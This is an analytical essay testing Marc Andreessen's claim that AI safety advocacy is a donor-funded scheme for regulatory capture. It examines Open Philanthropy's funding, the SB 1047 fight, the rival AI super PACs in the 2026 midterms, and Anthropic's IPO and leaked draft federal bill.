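Cruz had a stronger case about Matheny, who at the time of the order sat on the five-member trust that oversees Anthropic. The head of an organisation helping to write rules for AI developers should not also have been helping to oversee one.

A later case also has documented ties but uncertain influence. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that CSET received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021, almost all of its funding. While at the White House, Matheny brought in Ben Buchanan from CSET, and Buchanan later helped design the limits on chip exports to China. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, and Anthropic later lobbied to keep the limits. In 2025 Moskovitz moved his stake, by then reportedly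 worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict.

Buchanan said he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. The newspaper cautioned that donors often support people who already agree with them, so the ties do not prove that donors dictated anything. Open Philanthropy acknowledges in its conflict-of-interest policy that many of its staff have close personal ties to organisations that benefit from its grants, but says these ties can give staff useful knowledge as well as create conflicts.

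### Andreessen's two posts

On 30 December 2023 Politico published another article on EA in Washington, and Andreessen responded with two posts. In one he called AI safety "a cynical astroturf campaign" that protects large incumbents. An astroturf campaign looks like spontaneous public concern but has hidden funders. In the other post he told the movement's sincere believers to blame the companies that had hijacked it.

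In these posts, Andreessen portrays AI companies as schemers who use effective altruists. During the OpenAI crisis, the e/acc account Beff Jezos had made the opposite accusation, that EA was infiltrating a company. Andreessen was still using his Baptists and bootleggers model, but he was more sympathetic to the Baptists than in June, when he had suspected that the paid ones were also bootleggers.

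Politico's evidence fits Beff Jezos's version better than Andreessen's. To show that large companies had hijacked the movement, Andreessen would need evidence that they funded or directed it. The money Politico traced came from Moskovitz, who made his fortune at Facebook and has pledged to give most of it away. Moskovitz and Matheny both had ties to Anthropic, but in 2023 Anthropic was a two-year-old company challenging Google and OpenAI.

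Large companies had their own ways to reach Congress. Politico reported in early December that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and others were helping to fund AI fellows in the Senate through a scientific association. Lazzaro wrote that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, more than twice what Horizon's known donors gave it in three years.

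Like Andreessen, some of the critics Politico interviewed thought that EA's influence helped big technology firms. But they feared that talk of distant catastrophes would distract Congress from rules that would restrain those firms now, while he feared that it would lead to rules the firms would welcome. Only one of these can be the main effect, and Congress passed no general law on AI safety in the two years after Politico's first article.

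Patrick Collison, chief executive of the payments company Stripe, objected that the leaders of the AI laboratories and much of the public share the worry about AI. The laboratory leaders' worry will not persuade Andreessen, because his theory predicts that they will talk about danger. But in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI existed, Altman described superhuman AI as probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, and he had no OpenAI market position to protect then. Public concern is a bigger problem for the astroturf charge, because a campaign doesn't need to fake a concern that people already have. Andreessen could answer that the campaign created the concern, but he would then have to explain why so many people who had never heard of Open Philanthropy found it believable.

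#### "Absolutely not"

Andreessen also opposed proposals that had nothing to do with EA. On 14 November 2023, three days before the OpenAI firing, a non-profit called Responsible Innovation Labs launched a voluntary protocol for AI startups alongside the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. The group asked companies to secure internal support for responsible AI, forecast risks and benefits, be transparent, test their products and keep improving them (Axios, 2023). Thirty-five investors signed, including, according to Government Technology, General Catalyst, Bain Capital and Lux Capital. Andreessen responded "Absolutely not" to the pledge, according to Axios' *Why Silicon Valley doesn't agree on AI's future*.

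The cartel theory does not explain this answer very well. The signatories were venture capitalists who, like Andreessen, make money when startups succeed, and the pledge had no legal force. He may have expected voluntary standards to become law, as they sometimes do, and to burden startups most. But that objection applies to regulation in general, whoever pays for the campaign for it.

### The meetings with Biden officials

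Andreessen had supported Democratic presidential candidates from Bill Clinton to Hillary Clinton. In July 2024 he and Ben Horowitz endorsed Donald Trump, and Fortune (2024) summarised their reasons as taxes, AI and crypto. Andreessen gave at least $4.5 million to super PACs (political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums) supporting Trump, according to The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*. He and his wife had been small early investors in The Free Press.

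After the election, Andreessen told the podcaster Joe Rogan about meetings that spring with Biden officials. Washington Examiner's *Why this tech billionaire left a White House meeting last spring* quotes him as saying the officials expected two or three large AI companies, under complete government control, and would not let startups succeed. When Rogan asked what one does after such a meeting, Andreessen replied, "You go endorse Donald Trump!" He gave a similar account to The Free Press, and TechCrunch (2024) quotes him as saying officials told his firm "flat out" not to fund AI startups.

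If Andreessen's account is accurate, it is his best support for the cartel claim, because it would mean that officials planned one. But it is one man's recollection, made public after he had backed the other side. TechCrunch pointed out that nobody knew whom he had met or how they would describe the conversation. Altman disputed the account, according to All Global News' *Sam Altman Disputes Marc Andreessen's Account of AI Meetings with Biden Administration*. Altman was unlikely to admit to such a deal, but he would probably have known of one, since OpenAI was an obvious candidate for the protected group.

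An earlier version of the story, from Andreessen and Horowitz's July 2024 podcast, was milder. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, which is hostile to both investors, quotes a transcript in which the speaker, apparently Horowitz, complained that people in the White House thought they knew that startups would not matter and that "only a few companies will be able to field big models". This is a forecast about the cost of training, and many people in the industry made it too. Officials may have told the two investors that startups were a bad bet and that they meant to regulate the surviving companies closely, which left Andreessen with the impression that they wanted only a few companies to survive.

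The administration's public conduct is more consistent with officials predicting that there would be no AI startups than with their planning it. Raimondo had argued in November 2023 that commitments on AI safety could not come only from the biggest companies and had to extend "throughout the ecosystem", which would be an odd position for a government that wanted no startups. The executive order required reports from the largest developers but gave nobody a licence or a monopoly. In July 2024 the Commerce Department recommended against restricting the release of open models for the time being. These are the models small companies depend on most. Officials may still say things in private that never become policy.

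David Sacks, who became Trump's adviser on AI and crypto, later revived the story. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative campaign group, reported that Sacks replied "True" to a clip of Andreessen's account and added that the Biden staff had gone to Anthropic as soon as they left office. Andreessen had described what officials wanted, not where they would work next. Sacks's reply drew nearly 60 million views. Pirate Wires, which is unsympathetic to EA, found that most of Biden's senior AI staff had gone to universities and think tanks, and that some had joined AI companies.

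### Testing the cartel claim on SB 1047

A clearer test of Andreessen's theory came in February 2024, when Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. It would have required developers to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire outside auditors and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass deaths or $500 million of damage. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that didn't comply.

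a16z fought the bill. Brice (2024), in *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation*, describes Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, as a particularly forceful voice among the venture capitalists who opposed it. The firm's chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, wrote to Wiener that the bill's thresholds were arbitrary and could shift, so that startups would bear the burden.

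The final version of SB 1047 applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. It also covered modified versions of those models if the modification cost more than $10 million. Very few companies could spend that much, and almost every startup in a16z's portfolio would have been exempt. The bill therefore put a heavier burden on large companies than on their small rivals, which is the opposite of what a cartel would want.

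OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, although the theory of regulatory capture also predicts that the largest developers would support it. Altman, who would be the leading bootlegger in Andreessen's model, was therefore on Andreessen's side. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was building models large enough to fall under the bill, said California should probably pass it. Anthropic and xAI were both challengers, and a16z was an investor in xAI.

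Defenders of the theory could point out that OpenAI argued that AI safety rules should come from the federal government, so it may have preferred a national licensing system that would suit it better. They could also count Anthropic's success in getting amendments as regulatory capture, but those amendments mostly weakened the bill, for example by dropping a new state regulator and limiting the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. The changes helped every covered developer and created no new obstacles for small developers.

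a16z had a better argument than the cartel. Many startups build on open models that larger companies release free of charge, above all Meta's Llama. If SB 1047 had made Meta liable for what strangers did with a modified Llama, Meta might have stopped releasing new versions, and startups far below the thresholds would have suffered. The $10 million limit on modifications met part of this objection but not all of it. The harm would have been real, though it would have come from Meta's caution about a law that it opposed.

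#### The bill's sponsors

Opponents of SB 1047 also pointed to the money behind it. One of its three sponsoring organisations was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, and Open Philanthropy had granted the center more than $9 million. The other two were Encode Justice, a youth group that began by campaigning against biased algorithms, and Economic Security California Action, which works on incomes and corporate power. The critics were right that EA money helped finance an organisation that sought regulation, but "astroturf" is the wrong word for it because it was an openly declared sponsor.

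The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, came closer to fitting the bootlegger label, because he had co-founded Gray Swan, which sells tools for testing the safety of AI systems and might have gained customers if the bill had passed. When critics pointed this out, he gave up his shares and challenged the venture capitalists on the other side to do the same. a16z kept its AI investments, as one would expect of a venture capital firm, so its financial interest in the outcome lasted longer than his.

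The legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. One of his reasons was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous.

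## Election spending and the dispute over Anthropic, 2025 to December 2026

In 2025 the dispute over who pays for AI safety work moved into elections. Andreessen and Horowitz became the largest donors to a network of super PACs that opposes candidates who want stricter AI rules. Supporters of regulation built a rival network with help from Anthropic and its staff. Anthropic, which has long-standing ties to EA, then replaced Bankman-Fried and OpenAI's old board in the accelerationists' arguments.

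### The claim that donors pay for fear

a16z published its own version of the funding argument in September 2025. McCune (2025), in *The Precautionary Empire*, wrote that much of the energy behind regulation comes from advocacy groups financed by "large philanthropic networks and legacy corporations", and that their main tool is fear. He called this a classic case of Baptists and bootleggers, crediting Andreessen's 2023 essay, and said it was why a16z had built its political programme. He didn't name EA, or any donor or group, so readers cannot check the claim. A notice on the page attributes such posts to the individual employee and not to the firm, but an a16z policy article built on its co-founder's theory is probably close to Andreessen's own view.

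McCune groups together two kinds of funder with different interests. An established company gains when its smaller rivals struggle, while a foundation usually doesn't. His main example is again Dodd-Frank, but he uses it better than Andreessen did, pointing out that more than a thousand community banks have closed since it passed. But small American banks had been closing and merging for decades before 2010. He also carelessly described SB 1047 as "banning open source", though the bill contained no such ban.

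In a post on X that November, David Sacks, by then working for Trump, blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" financed by EA billionaires, as Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*. Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture who has mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk from AI. She traces much of their money to Dustin Moskovitz, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and Bankman-Fried. She calculates that together they have put more than $1 billion into efforts to study or mitigate the risk, with Open Philanthropy "by far" the largest donor.

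"Study or mitigate" appears to include both advocacy and technical research on controlling AI systems, some of which Open Philanthropy has funded at AI companies. The total therefore doesn't show how much was spent on persuading the public or Congress, though Sacks called it "propaganda money". Bankman-Fried's share should be interpreted with particular care because most of his AI money bought shares in Anthropic.

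Sacks cited a poll as evidence that the money had worked. In it, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39 per cent of Americans. But the two countries differ in many ways other than the presence of EA donors. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the dangers the billionaires talk about. Weiss-Blatt maintains that the movement is "a top down one". She may be right about the organisations on her map but wrong about the public, since people can dislike AI without having heard of any of those organisations.

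Roytburg does not mention Andreessen. McCune's article appeared two months before Sacks's post and contains no funding total. The billion-dollar figure comes from Weiss-Blatt, and Sacks made the accusation of propaganda, though Andreessen may well agree with the billion-dollar claim.

### Leading the Future

The super PAC Leading the Future launched in August 2025. Moore (2025), in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook*, reported that it had raised $100 million from backers including a16z and meant to unseat politicians who favoured stricter regulation. According to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker that draws on election filings, the lead committee passes money to Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. Building the Future, a late addition to the network, backs candidates who welcome data centres. The network's main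 policy aim is a single federal framework for AI that would override stronger state laws.

The founders copied Fairshake, a crypto super PAC that a16z had also financed. Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, explained the method in 2025. Fairshake gave to candidates who were going to win anyway, then attacked a few opponents to deter others. In 2024 it spent $10 million against Katie Porter, a critic of crypto who was running for the Senate in California. The advertisements accused her of mistreating her staff and didn't mention crypto, which few voters cared about. She might have lost without them, but other politicians could see that the industry would spend heavily against its opponents.

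Andreessen gave Leading the Future $12.5 million on 22 August 2025 and another $12.5 million on 11 February 2026. Horowitz matched him on both days. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together gave another $25 million. These four supplied about 93 per cent of the $80.8 million that Citation Needed counts for the whole network.

Brockman's spending is hard to reconcile with Andreessen's theory. Brockman is president of OpenAI, one of the industry's largest incumbents, and he was paying to defeat the movement that Andreessen had accused of protecting incumbents. He may hope for federal rules that suit OpenAI, which would be a form of regulatory capture, but in that case Andreessen is helping him get them.

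The network claims to have raised much more than its filings show. It told NOTUS that it and its affiliates had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but the filings for that period came to $50.8 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). By April 2026 it claimed more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The larger figures include nonprofit groups such as Build American AI, which runs "grassroots" campaigns against regulation and does not have to name its donors. Andreessen's charge of astroturfing applies at least as well to this arrangement.

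a16z's spending on AI was only part of its political giving. Latin Times, relaying a New York Times count, put the disclosed federal contributions of the firm and its founders at more than $115 million for the 2026 elections, ahead of George Soros and Elon Musk. Much of the rest went to crypto politics.

#### The race against Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, wrote the RAISE Act, the state's safety law for the most advanced AI models. When he ran for Congress in Manhattan, Think Big spent $8.2 million against him, nearly all of what Leading the Future's network spent opposing candidates.

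Bores also had rich supporters. Jobs and Democracy PAC, the Democratic arm of the rival Public First network, spent $13.2 million on his behalf according to Citation Needed's *Public First*, while Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* puts the figure at $15 million. He lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher in June 2026. Leading the Future got the result it wanted, but its side spent less, so money is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Bores later told The Intercept that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

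#### The money for regulation

Public First opened a few months after Leading the Future, to counter it. Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded its parent nonprofit, Public First Action. Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Both gifts were for public education and policy work, and Anthropic (2026) states that Public First Action cannot use them to influence any candidate's election.

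That restriction separates Anthropic from the campaigns less than it seems to, because a nonprofit with $40 million for education can spend more of its other money on elections. Transformer's tracker shows that Public First Action supplied about $15.4 million of the $20.7 million that Jobs and Democracy PAC had raised by the end of September, so most of the money behind Bores came through an organisation that does not have to disclose its donors. Public First Action said in June that it had raised over $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Anthropic had given only a quarter of this by then, and the public cannot see who gave most of the rest.

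Anthropic's staff also gave directly to the super PACs, which can spend the money on candidates. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money, as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) reported. He and five colleagues gave nearly $3.2 million in total, according to Citation Needed's records.

Filings list donors' employers but not their beliefs, so it is harder to say how much of this was EA money. Neither tracker lists Moskovitz among the top donors. But EA's supporters did try to help. On the day Bores entered the race, Alexander asked his readers to donate to the campaign, and noted that a thousand effective altruists giving $7,000 each would provide $7 million that could go straight to candidates. He added that people tied to FTX had led an earlier attempt at political organising, and that the exchange's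 collapse had "poisoned the well".

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spent on federal races, according to Citation Needed | $37.6 million in 50 races | $23.3 million in 14 races (to October 2026) |
| Spent on Bores | $8.2 million against | $13.2 million for |
| Fundraising claimed, with nonprofits | Over $140 million (April 2026) | Over $80 million (June 2026) |
| Largest known donors | Andreessen and Horowitz, $50 million; the Brockmans, $25 million | Anthropic, $40 million to the nonprofit |

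Leading the Future had more money than its opponents, but it didn't overwhelm them. Sacks's billion-dollar figure isn't comparable to the totals in the table because it counts research grants made over many years, not political money from a single election cycle.

#### The midterm results

After the primaries, Leading the Future became cautious. According to Bot Mutiny, it had spent only $7.4 million on general election races by 26 October and reported having $34 million left. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated that 5 per cent of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general election races. He attributed the retreat to voters' anger about data centres and jobs. If he is right, those concerns, rather than the literature on human extinction, turned people against AI, which is hard to reconcile with Sacks's account of where the distrust came from.

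The network's largest expenditure in the general election was $5.2 million for Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First, a rival group, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that crypto and AI super PACs together lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be called. Most of that money came from crypto, so the count is better evidence about a16z's wider political programme than about AI. Overall win rates are no better a measure, because they include safe races. White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* shows that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Leading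 the Future spread its money over 50 races in the same way. It may still have bought goodwill from the winners, which will only become visible when Congress votes on AI.

### Anthropic as the new target

Andreessen's donations in 2026 are better documented than his opinions. In a post on 10 June he reportedly mocked a future with "the only AI", which allies took to be the future that effective altruists want. The phrase refers to neither EA nor Anthropic. It fits his 2023 complaint that regulation would leave the public with a few approved suppliers, although here there is only one.

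Anthropic was by then in open conflict with the Trump administration, which Andreessen had helped to elect. In *Is AI Really Taking All the Jobs?*, Gillespie (2026) interviewed Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark that month about a government "clampdown" on the company and its refusal to permit mass surveillance and fully automated weapons. A company that has captured its regulator is not usually in open conflict with it. Capture could still happen in Congress or the states, where Anthropic has been more active.

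a16z has its own reasons to dislike Anthropic, since it has invested in two of the company's competitors, OpenAI and xAI. Rules that Anthropic can live with more easily than they can would cost a16z money, as would any loss of customers to Anthropic.

#### Anthropic's wealth and EA

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 and raised more than $80 billion. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes a New York Times article reporting that Moskovitz, one of the company's earliest investors, had also been a non-voting observer on its board. The newspaper expected his investment to be worth billions. Moskovitz, the largest funder of AI safety work, thus has a large financial stake in an AI company, which supports Andreessen's suspicion better than anything he cited in 2023.

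But Moskovitz doesn't behave much like a bootlegger. He had moved his stake to his charity in 2025, and as the shares went on sale he publicly worried that Anthropic and AI were advancing too fast for society to control. Andreessen could reply that talk of danger advertises a product's power, but that would be an odd way for an investor to advertise, since a government that believed the warnings might slow the company down.

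Anthropic is also connected to effective altruism through its staff. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes leaving the funder after nearly seven years to help design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude. Shultz (2026), a critic of the movement, writes in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* that the share sale has made many effective altruists on the staff rich. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity and that the company has pledged 5 per cent of its shares. If much of this goes to AI safety groups, their budgets will depend on the share price of a company they are supposed to scrutinise, which is a more serious conflict of interest than a researcher's salary from Open Philanthropy.

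#### The leaked draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. To block a model, according to Hashim's *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026), the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or to outside evaluators. The court would have to weigh the harm to the developer of blocking the model, but not the harm of leaving it in use. Evaluators could certify themselves. The bill would also override state laws in California, New York and Illinois on frontier AI,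 meaning the most advanced models.

A company that drafts lenient rules for itself is attempting regulatory capture in the ordinary sense, so Andreessen's warning about lawmaking looks sound here. But he specifically predicted a cartel, with licences that keep startups out, and Hashim describes no such thing in the draft. Evaluators who certify themselves would make compliance cheap for everybody. The draft's most controversial feature, a federal law that overrides state laws, is also part of the programme of Andreessen's own super PAC.

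Anthropic's draft bill infuriated AI safety advocates, the supposed Baptists. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which campaigns for AI safety laws, said it made him "viscerally angry", and Hashim judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, already before the House. In February Anthropic (2026) had said that Public First Action would oppose overriding state laws unless Congress enacted stronger safeguards. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered that the draft had gone to a few congressional offices and left out some of what the company wanted. He promised to revise the language on state laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that when a company circulates a bill, it shows what it is asking for. If AI safety advocates were working for Anthropic, they would have praised the draft or kept quiet.

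#### Who the state laws cover

The state laws fit the cartel theory poorly. In New York, only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Anthropic is well above that line, and almost every startup is far below it. McCune warned in 2025 that the act would create barriers for AI developers. He is partly right, because a growing company would face the new costs just as it became large enough to challenge the leaders, but a company with that much revenue can afford to write a safety plan.

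*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) answered the capture theory in general, citing a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics without company ties. More than half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and 72 per cent wanted more priority for safety research. Alexander is an ally of the movement, and researchers worried about AI may have been more likely to respond to the survey. Even so, a plot by a few companies cannot easily explain so much concern among people they don't employ.

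Some of the sharpest recent criticism of EA concerns its closeness to the AI companies. In an interview linked in Hashim's article, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI and prominent advocate of caution, urged people who prioritise safety to leave the frontier companies. In *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering*, Scharpf (2026), an economist who works in international development, accused the technology industry of using the movement to improve its image. Her charge resembles Andreessen's 2023 claim that companies had hijacked the sincere believers. Following Bengio's advice would weaken Anthropic's influence over those believers but also free them to campaign for stricter rules than Anthropic wants, which is the opposite of what Andreessen is paying for.
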